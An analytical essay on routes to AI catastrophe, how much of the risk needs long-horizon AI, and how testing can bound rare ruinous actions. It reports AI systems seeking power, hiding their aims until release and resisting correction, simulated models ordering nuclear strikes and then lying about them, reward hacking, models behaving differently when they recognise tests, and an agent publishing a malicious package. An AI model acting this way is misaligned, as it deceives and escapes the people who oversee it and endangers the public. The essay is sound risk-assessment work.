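An AI that gives a dangerous answer takes one step, and a person has to do the rest. In other accounts of AI catastrophe, the AI does nearly everything itself over months or years. Myopia takes away an AI's reasons to pursue distant aims, so how much danger it could remove depends on what the AI has to do in each case. The published routes to catastrophe fall into four classes:

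| Class | What the AI has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct step** | Take one action, after which the harm follows by itself | Wiping the only copy of a hospital's records |
| **Relayed step** | Take one action that people or released code then carry further | Releasing a worm |
| **Single-task campaign** | Take many steps toward the goal of one bounded task | Breaking into a company to pass a test |
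| **Sustained agency** | Pursue an aim across many tasks and adjust to obstacles | Gathering money and influence for years in order to take control |

A model whose objective covers only its current step has no incentive for a single-task campaign or for sustained agency. A model whose objective covers a whole episode still has an incentive for a single-task campaign, like the cheating agents in the MONA experiments. Neither limit on the objective prevents a direct or relayed step.

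### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a detailed argument for a route that needs sustained agency. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Their models are also good enough to show them what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

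| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Where planning comes in |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | Planning is one of the properties |
| **2.** There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Planning is useful for much of the work that people want done |
| **3.** It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | A system may hide its aims until people release it |
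| **4.** Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The systems plan to gain and keep power |
| **5.** This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The systems keep their power when people try to take it back |
| **6.** The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | Nowhere, as this is a judgment about the outcome |

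Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. He published this estimate in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He describes the numbers as subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

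The first five premises all concern AIs that plan, but planning doesn't require a long horizon. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner has long-term goals, or any goals between tasks. He counts the Go program AlphaGo, whose plans end with the game, as a planner. A myopic system could therefore have all three properties in the first premise.

A system's time horizon matters more in premises 3 to 5. A dangerous system might behave well until its release and so look attractive to deploy, but Carlsmith notes that it would do this only if it cared enough about what came afterwards. He also gives limited horizons as one reason the damage in premise 4 might never occur. He expects myopic agents to be more willing to give up power once they have finished using it, which makes a permanent loss of human control less likely.

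If short horizons halved the probabilities of premises 4 and 5, the product would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. The halving is invented, but it shows that short horizons could remove most of this risk without making any premise false.

Carlsmith thinks myopia "might well help" but gives two reasons why developers may not achieve it. People have long-term aims, such as running a factory or pursuing a political goal, and they will want AI to do that work. Training on tasks with many steps also seems likely to produce agents with longer horizons. He adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm quickly, so a horizon short enough to be safe in one system may be too long in a more capable one.

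Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it differs from an ordinary accident. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain such a problem before it became existential.

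This reasoning depends on people having time to step in, so it is weaker if they have already given a system a great deal of power and its first wrong step takes effect immediately. Carlsmith points out that a system in control of automated weapons can use them, and that one skilled in science could design a new virus. But his estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI helps the wrong people, or in which a system pursues the wrong objective without seeking power. We therefore can't use the 5% to judge whether those catastrophes are more or less likely than the one he describes.

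### How other researchers divide the dangers

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They ask whether one group created the technology, whether it expected a major impact, whether it expected a serious risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers give six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is accountable for the technology.
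- **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect a large impact.
- **Worse than expected:** the creators wanted a large impact but did not expect it to be harmful.
- **Willful indifference:** the creators foresaw the harm and allowed it.
- **Criminal weaponization:** criminals or terrorists intended the harm.
- **State weaponization:** a government intended it.

Every case fits one of these types. The paper points out that this alone doesn't make the list useful, because sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. It sorts them by accountability because that bears on which laws and policies might help.

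Knowing who is accountable for a harm doesn't settle how much the AI has to do to cause it. In one of Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" stories, an email assistant suggests replies and privately explains to users why each is a good idea. Users accept its suggestions more often when the explanation makes them nervous about offending somebody. The assistant therefore learns to emphasize how easily other people take offense, and it takes years for everyone to notice that users have come to distrust one another.

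The assistant never plans this outcome. It gets feedback as soon as a user sends a message, so a perfectly myopic system could learn the same habit. The harm continues because users keep coming back and the company keeps the product running, so it can build up over years without an AI that plans that far ahead.

Another of Critch and Russell's stories does involve sustained agency. Competing companies adopt software that manages staff, and eventually it runs almost every company without people. A group of these companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web". They pursue profit, size and market share, and people come to rely on them for basic needs. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, nobody can easily shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen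 begin to run out. The companies pursue their aims for years and overcome obstacles along the way, though no single system has to plan the disaster.

*Rogue AIs* is part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, which covers four hazards: competitive pressure, malicious use, organizational failures that lead to accidents, and rogue AIs that pursue goals against people's interests. Only the last depends on the AI having aims of its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it unique to AI, whereas many other dangerous technologies also pose the other three.

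Even the rogue AI hazard includes some short-term behavior. One mechanism is proxy gaming, which is much the same as the reward hacking in the MONA experiments. In 2016 an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling three targets without ever finishing the race. Resistance to shutdown can also be part of a single-task campaign. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until it has brought the coffee.

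Other mechanisms in *Rogue AIs* take much longer. People might gradually hand control to groups of AIs that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. *Rogue AIs* calls a change in an AI's goals over time goal drift, and describes its discussion of goal drift as the most speculative part. Its discussion of power-seeking draws heavily on Carlsmith, so their agreement adds little independent support.

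*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes by how the harm builds up. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

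She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake material has polluted public debate. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. The scenario doesn't show how likely such a world is, but is meant to show that researchers could underestimate the total danger if they study each problem separately.

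Either kind of catastrophe could involve a single step or sustained agency:

| | One step by an AI | Sustained agency by AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive** | An AI launches nuclear weapons | A superintelligent AI takes control |
| **Accumulative** | One faulty update causes a collapse after years of smaller failures | Automated companies slowly use up what people need to live |

In the bottom left cell, the final step may need almost no skill. Cascades through connected systems have so far stopped well short of global collapse, but this is evidence only about the systems that existed at the time. If people become less able to recover, a mistake that now sets one company back a day could do far more damage later.

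### Ten routes compared

The table below covers ten routes from these sources, including a nuclear strike, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated with language models in *Nuclear Deployed!*.

| Route | Source | Class | What keeps the harm going | Last good chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI orders a nuclear strike | Xu and colleagues | Direct step | The weapons, then retaliation | Before the launch |
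| A minor fault tips a weakened society into collapse | Kasirzadeh | Direct step, after a long build-up | Systems that depend on one another | During the build-up |
| AI-written hate speech, made for testing a filter, leaks | Critch and Russell | Relayed step | People who copy and reuse it | Before the leak |
| A private laboratory uses AI to make a pathogen | Kasirzadeh | Relayed step | The people in the laboratory, then the disease | Before the pathogen gets out |
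| An email assistant makes its users distrust one another | Critch and Russell | Relayed step, many times over | The users and the company | When somebody notices the pattern |
| Trading programs crash a stock market | Critch and Russell | Single-task campaign | Other trading programs | During the crash or soon afterwards |
| Hijacked household devices attack a power grid | Kasirzadeh | Single-task campaign | The attackers and the devices | Before the grid fails |
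| Automated companies exhaust vital resources | Critch and Russell | Sustained agency | The companies, and people's dependence on them | Before people depend on them |
| AIs that control important services drift toward new goals | *Rogue AIs* | Sustained agency | The AIs | Before people hand over control |
| AIs seek power and permanently disempower humanity | Carlsmith | Sustained agency | The AIs | Before they can resist correction |

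Some of these routes could go in a different class. The market crash is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No program had the goal of causing a crash, so one could also treat each trade as a step whose effects the other programs passed on. People reversed the damage afterwards, which makes this the mildest event in the table despite the sum involved.

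The pathogen route also involves long-term planning, but by a person, who has to work toward the weapon for months while the AI only has to answer questions. Making the AI myopic would leave that person's aims unchanged. A person with long-term aims might also want a far-sighted AI. *Rogue AIs* mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's speculation that a ruler such as Vladimir Putin might build AIs with ambitious goals and little supervision. Such a ruler would have no reason to choose myopic training.

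The last column shows why the time available is a poor measure of how easily people could stop a harm. A takeover may take years and give people many chances to intervene, but the AI has a reason to hide its actions and make backup copies of itself. Carlsmith notes that such a system could keep behaving well long after its release, until open resistance became worthwhile. A direct step involves no such opponent, but people may have only one chance to prevent it.

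### Would a language model order a nuclear strike?

A nuclear strike is the clearest example of a single step that could cause a catastrophe directly. Nobody can call a ballistic missile back after launch, and the other side may retaliate before anyone can explain that the launch was a mistake. An AI could order a strike without any plan beyond the current crisis, if people had given it the means.

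Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four invented scenarios. In two, the model led a country at war whose goal was either to dominate others or to resist an invasion. In the other two, the model worked in a biology laboratory, and its goal was either to win international recognition or to fight pandemics. The catastrophic action was a nuclear strike in the war scenarios and human gene editing in the laboratory scenarios.

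In a war scenario, the model chose one of 13 actions each round, such as sending a message, analyzing tactics or using a weapon, and exactly one of the 13 was catastrophic. A second model described what happened next and was set to make things go badly after 75% of actions, so that the pressure grew. The first model had full authority to act. Its instructions encouraged it to ask a superior for permission if it was uncertain, and the superior always refused. A run ended when the first model took the catastrophic action or after 30 rounds.

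The paper reports 14,400 runs, but only 4,800 tested whether a model would take the catastrophic action. Half of those were set in the laboratory, so the evidence about nuclear strikes comes from the other 2,400, or 100 runs for each model in each war scenario.

Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios. In some cases, in up to 80% of the runs that ended in the catastrophic action, the model had asked its superior for permission and been refused. Almost all models ordered a strike more often when resisting an invasion than when seeking dominance. Xu and colleagues suggest that avoiding a loss may have seemed a better justification.

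Better reasoning did not reliably make models safer. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a reasoning test took the catastrophic action less often. But models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1, took it unusually often.

These rates look less extreme when compared with chance. A program that picked one of the 13 actions at random in every round would order a strike in about 91% of runs ($1 - (12/13)^{30}$). A model that ordered one in 50% of runs would need only about a 2.3% chance of choosing it in each round, because each run had 30 rounds and one strike was enough. Still, being somewhat more careful than a random number generator doesn't make a model fit to control nuclear weapons.

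In further tests, mostly with GPT-4o, the model took the catastrophic action more often when the scenario described that action as more effective and when more of the model's other actions went badly. It did so less often when the scenario described worse consequences. The importance of the task had no clear effect. Giving the model the option to withdraw from the decision made the catastrophic action much rarer, but the model still chose it frequently.

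Instructions requiring GPT-4o to get permission first worked better. Under them, it took the catastrophic action without approval in at most 10 of 1,000 runs of any scenario. Xu and colleagues conclude that written restrictions do not guarantee safety. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for calendar entries but not for nuclear strikes.

The remaining 9,600 or so runs tested honesty. If a model had acted without asking, its superior asked what had happened. The models lied or gave vague answers at rates from 1% to 99%, and they often blamed somebody else. GPT-4o's deception rate rose from 15.3% to 72.0% as the consequences of admitting responsibility worsened. Proponents of myopia worry mainly about deception in which a model gives up reward now for a later gain. A false answer about a past action may involve no such sacrifice, so a short horizon would not obviously prevent it.

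Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may not capture how real decisions work. The models chose from a short list that included the strike, and the scenario was built to keep going wrong. A model may also treat such a scenario as fiction. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The study shows that a model can choose an irreversible action without being told to, but its rates don't estimate how often this would happen in a real crisis.

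The decision to use nuclear weapons is one step that governments can prevent AI from taking. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and other countries have no inspections to verify compliance.

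They also leave room for AI to influence the person who decides. If an AI wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. The AI's step would then be relayed through the president instead of direct, and the outcome would depend on whether the president had the time and information to doubt the report.

### What share of the danger needs a far-sighted AI?

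Nobody appears to have measured what share of routes to AI catastrophe need sustained agency, and the answer depends heavily on which routes are counted. Three of the ten routes in the table do, or 30%, but the number of routes is arbitrary. Critch and Russell have four more stories in which systems cause harm without long-term aims, including one about a chatbot that gives the same bad advice to groups of friends and one about software that mediates between governments. Adding all four lowers the share to 3 of 14, or 21%.

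Kasirzadeh describes two thought experiments about takeover, in which an AI destroys humanity to make paperclips or uses up the Earth's resources to prove a mathematical theorem. Listing these separately as well would raise the share to 5 of 16, or 31%, without changing the danger. The same problem affects larger collections, such as *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published taxonomies, including Critch and Russell's. Counting its entries would show which dangers researchers have written about most, but not which are most likely.

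It would be better to compare probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate covers catastrophes from power-seeking AI, so working out their share also requires the probability of an existential catastrophe by every other route. Suppose that this is 2% or 10%, both invented figures, and that no two routes occur together:

| Power-seeking AI | Share if other routes total 2% | Share if other routes total 10% |
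|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 33% | 9% |
| **5%** | 71% | 33% |
| **10%** | 83% | 50% |
| **40%** | 95% | 80% |

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% alone moves the share in the middle column from a third to nearly all. Without a comparable estimate for the other routes, a precise figure would be mostly guesswork.

The answer also depends on whether we count disasters or deaths. Suppose that over some period, AIs without long-term goals are expected to cause ten disasters that kill 10,000 people each, and that there is a 1% chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people. The takeover then accounts for about 0.1% of expected disasters but 99.9% of expected deaths, because 1% of 8 billion is 80 million and the ten disasters kill 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a single wrong step starts a nuclear war that kills 4 billion, the takeover's share of expected deaths falls to about two-thirds.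 That share therefore depends mostly on whether any one-step route can reach global scale, even if it very rarely does.

Carlsmith's probabilities imply that the share of AI catastrophes involving power-seeking depends on how much damage counts as a catastrophe. His first four premises together give a 13.5% chance of power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, and his fifth implies that 60% of these cases stop short of disempowering humanity. Lowering the threshold from existential catastrophe to trillion-dollar damage therefore adds cases of power-seeking, but it also adds many accidents and attacks.

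It may not be possible to divide the danger of an accumulative catastrophe into shares. If a collapse needs both years of damage and a final trigger, preventing either would prevent that collapse, so each could be assigned 100% of the responsibility and the shares would add up to 200%. Preventing the damage is the better target, though, because if society remains fragile, another trigger may come along the following year.

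### The case for each view

The strongest reason to think that far-sighted AI carries most of the risk is that it would resist people's attempts to recover. *Rogue AIs*, like Carlsmith, contrasts such AI with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which do not resist a clean-up. People have survived many kinds of accidents and attacks and usually learn from them, but an opponent that anticipates their response could prevent them from learning in time.

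*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) takes this view further. Osogami argues that individual actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can easily identify and exclude harmful ones. In his view, the danger comes from sequences of thousands or millions of optimized actions, whose combined effect nobody can be sure of. In its simplest form, his proposal would let an agent take $T$ steps on its own once people know that sequences of $T - 1$ steps carry very low risk.

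That rule requires single steps that are already safe. Developers can forbid an agent to launch a nuclear strike, but they can't forbid every click in a web browser or every command that deletes a folder. Whether such an action is harmful depends on the circumstances, such as whether the folder holds the only copy of the files. Osogami deliberately leaves circumstances out of his measure because regulators can't observe them reliably. His argument therefore works better for agents with a short list of simple actions than for the general-purpose agents people now use.

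Critch and Russell take the opposing view. They write that large-scale harm, including extinction, can come from many systems interacting or from people misusing systems that do exactly what their users want, as well as from a single misaligned system. Kasirzadeh adds that researchers have tended to treat social harms and existential risks as separate subjects, and so have paid little attention to how one could lead to the other.

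Critch has argued that researchers should focus on cases in which many people delegate work to many AIs. Carlsmith replies that he would feel substantially better about the future if each AI reliably did what its own designers intended. They disagree about whether people with obedient AIs would cooperate. The production web suggests they might not, because every company in it has a good commercial reason to automate.

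Much of the disagreement about myopia is over how many one-step harms people could contain. If they can contain nearly all of them, as Carlsmith expects, far-sighted AI probably accounts for most of the existential risk, and myopia would be a valuable protection. Recorded accidents support him so far, since none has come close to ending civilization, but they happened when AIs had little control over weapons, laboratories or power grids. A single step by an AI could contribute to a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and either could spread too fast for people to contain.

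Accident and misuse seem the more likely routes to disasters that kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars in damage. Today's agents already have the access needed to cause some of these disasters, and the people who granted it did the long-term work. Sustained agency seems much more important for the permanent loss of human control, since somebody or something has to keep control from people who want it back. Both judgments rest on arguments and a few cases, and a single large accident could overturn the first part of Carlsmith's reasoning about containment.

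## Can testing show that a ruinous step is rare enough?

If people can't contain every disaster that one wrong step sets off, they need some assurance that an AI will hardly ever take such a step. Developers usually seek it through testing, and how much testing they need depends on how much harm a single mistake can do.

### When mistakes are affordable

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much. In such a setting, people care only about an AI's average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irrecoverable damage.

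Developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to foresee every difficult situation. Suppose an agent starts putting a new kind of invoice in the wrong folder. Staff notice after a hundred invoices, developers retrain the agent on the corrected examples, and the company has lost an afternoon's work. Christiano expresses this as a limit on the total loss compared with a well-behaved AI. Up to a constant factor, the loss should grow no faster than

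$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ (rho) is the largest loss that any one decision can cause, and $k$ is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results. With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 per decision over 100 million. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple training problems, and Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

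The limit is useful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy a hospital's only records, $\rho$ is so large that the limit allows a total loss. Developers can retrain the agent so that it never repeats the mistake, but retraining does not restore the records.

Christiano argues that the low-stakes case can still be very risky, even though it excludes the sudden, irreversible change found in many accounts of AI catastrophe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AIs are doing, the situation can deteriorate in small steps that nobody is able to judge. Critch and Russell's email assistant, which gradually teaches its users to distrust one another, would be a mild example. The low-stakes condition is also hard to meet, because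 it requires that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

### How rare is rare enough?

In a high-stakes setting the first error is already too late, so average performance matters less than the chance that no ruinous error ever happens. If each action has a probability $p$ of being ruinous and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in $N$ actions is

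$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each action has a one in a billion chance of being ruinous, the chance of at least one ruinous action in a billion is 63%. Numbers of this size are realistic, since people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When the total risk is small, it is close to the risk per action times the number of actions, so keeping it to 1% over a billion actions requires a risk per action of about one in 100 billion.

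Suppose that a developer runs $n$ tests and sees no failure. A system with failure rate $p$ passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand tests without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand times, and supporting a claim of less than once in a billion takes about three billion such tests.

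| Risk per action | Chance of disaster in a million actions | Chance of disaster in a billion actions | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in a million** | 63% | Almost 100% | 3 million |
| **1 in a billion** | 0.1% | 63% | 3 billion |
| **1 in 100 billion** | 0.001% | 1% | 300 billion |

To be 95% sure that the total risk in use stays below 1%, a developer thus needs about 300 failure-free tests for every action the system will later take. This bound is cautious, because the true failure rate may be far below it. But a less cautious method isn't very reassuring either. A tester who initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees $n$ tests without a failure, should put the probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses at about one half.

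*Five nines* is engineers' name for 99.999% reliability, and even this is hard to demonstrate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often language models fail on school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. On one type of problem, three models failed between 0.025% and 0.061% of the time, or at best about once in 3,900 attempts. Where a model never failed, the study could say only that the rate was below about 5.3 in a million. (The 3/n rule gives 3 in a million, and the higher figure matches a stricter confidence level.)

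A developer who ran a thousand tests a second would finish three billion in 35 days and 300 billion in about nine and a half years. Large companies could run more at once, so the number of tests may not be the main obstacle. The tests also have to resemble the situations the system will meet.

### What a billion perfect tests may be worth

The formulas above assume that each action is a separate trial with the same chance of failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes how engineers model reliability for systems ranging from a coin toss to a language model. For ordinary software, engineers assume that the version is fixed and that uses are independent, though one use may affect the next if the program doesn't reset completely. For language models, the paper lists more complex methods that account for long interactions and for failures that differ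 in severity. If reliability also depends on the user, a hospital may learn little about its own risk from an average over all users.

Copies of one model can fail together on the same unusual input, as agents might when installing an update. Suppose a billion actions fall into 1,000 groups of a million, and every copy in a group meets the same situation and reacts identically. If the average risk per action is still one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is only about one in a million, compared with 63% if the actions were independent.

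For a harm that needs only one ruinous step, this correlation lowers the chance of disaster at a given average failure rate, but it also makes that rate much harder to establish. If the billion tests cover only 1,000 situations in the same way, they give about as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests. A perfect record then shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of situations trigger the failure. If the system then meets 1,000 new situations, the chance that at least one is ruinous could still be as high as 95%.

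Real models fall in between, because their answers vary at random and small changes in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in a thousand. The first estimate is far too small to check by direct sampling, but other requests showed similar jumps. A tester who tried only the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the reworded one.

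OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests more representative of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

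The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were better than that assumption for most of the behaviors that had changed substantially.

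This is useful evidence about fairly common misbehavior. For ruinous errors it has the same sample-size problem, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Agents with tools are harder to test because the result of an action depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 work sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. Without that access, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time. Because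 the judge was also a model, these results don't prove that the simulation got every important detail right.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A copy of GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A myopic model would have no reason to behave well in a test just to get released, which should make its results more informative, but recognizing a test can still change what it does. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after convincing itself that it was in a simulation, so wrongly believing it is being tested can make a model less careful with real systems.

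### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for one to turn up. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, which Christiano had proposed, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They built a filter for a model that continued short stories. The filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured, and an injury that got through represented a catastrophe. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers then trained it on those examples.

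Training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find each miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes to the text and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But they still found misses, and the researchers found more blatant ones when they attacked the filter themselves. This kind of search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't rule out others when it finds none. It also doesn't measure how often failures would occur in ordinary use, because the attackers choose the text.

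Of 100,033 ordinary story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the filter missed two or three of these, too few to tell whether the extra training had helped. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure highly reliable systems and that researchers need better methods.

Importance sampling is one such method. The tester makes the failure artificially common and then corrects for having done so:

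$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The tester draws $k$ samples $x_i$ from an altered process, $q$, and scores each one $h(x_i)$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester then multiplies each score by $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, the sample's likelihood under the real process, $p$, divided by its likelihood under the altered one. The average of these products estimates the real failure rate. Suppose an altered model fails in a tenth of its answers, and each failing answer is 100,000 times as likely from it as from the real model. Of 1,000 answers, about 100 fail, and each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is 100 / 100,000 / 1,000, or one in a million.

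Angell and colleagues built their altered model by changing the target model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needs, they could estimate risks of around one in 10,000. They also showed that a single answer to each request is poor evidence. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the experiments covered single answers, not long tasks with tools.

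Testers can't use importance sampling if they can't find a way to make the failure happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often very small models would choose one particular word or part of a word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked its estimates against more than four billion random samples. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, but it often depended on finding an input that triggered the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random code. Nobody can feasibly search for a text that produces a chosen code, although the probability of that code is easy to calculate. A model that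 misbehaves only when it sees a hard-to-guess clue could pose the same problem.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models. They report that search-based methods often estimate the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, while an extrapolation method tends to put them too high. Which method is better depends on how harmful each error is. For a ruinous step, an overestimate wastes effort, but a false zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

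Another approach treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones and estimates the probability of each step separately. For example, if one answer in ten exceeds a certain length, one in ten of those exceeds a greater length, and so on for six steps, then one answer in a million reaches the final length. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten openly available models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the models' internals. But their prompts came from an artificial random process, and they warn that the results do not estimate rates in real use. The approach also needs a measure that rises gradually toward the failure. Length is such a measure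 for long answers, but an agent may give no partial sign that it is about to delete the wrong database.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer, even when that probability is tiny. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. For example, suppose the worst request in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 100,000 has a probability of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. A developer could therefore expect such a request after release without having seen one nearly as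 bad in testing.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low. The deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but a billion requests is a million times more than a thousand. They expect the pattern to continue that far but did not check it. They also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses.

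These methods can help developers learn much more from the same number of tests, and they should probably use them. But none of the experiments measured how often an agent with real tools takes a ruinous step, and an estimate of a very small probability from a few hundred samples is reliable only if its assumptions hold.

### Guarding only the dangerous actions

Most actions can't be ruinous, so perhaps only a few need such strong guarantees. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a billion calls would include 8 million irreversible ones. If one in a thousand of those could be ruinous when the agent gets it wrong, there would be 8,000 dangerous actions, and keeping the total risk to 1% would require an error rate of about 1.25 in a million on each. A developer could support that claim with 2.4 million tests without a failure, instead of 300 billion.

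This saving depends on recognizing the dangerous actions beforehand. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the 8,000 dangerous actions, leaving 80 unguarded, and the agent has a one in a thousand chance of getting each of those wrong. The chance of a disaster from these actions alone is then 7.7%. For that chance to be at most 1%, the detector could miss no more than ten of the 8,000, or one in 800. Showing that a detector is this reliable would take a test of about 2,400 dangerous examples without a miss.

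Ziegler and colleagues' test happened to include about that many injuries, and their filter missed two or three. Even with two misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about one in 390, twice the rate allowed here. The filter also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. A detector that blocked the same share of a billion harmless actions would raise about 250 million false alarms. Detecting injuries in stories is a different task from detecting dangerous commands, so these figures give only a rough idea of the difficulty.

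Sometimes a dangerous action looks harmless, as when an agent clearing an old test folder followed links to a developer's working files and deleted them. The case for concentrating on a few actions is much stronger when people can list them in advance, as they can with launching a weapon.

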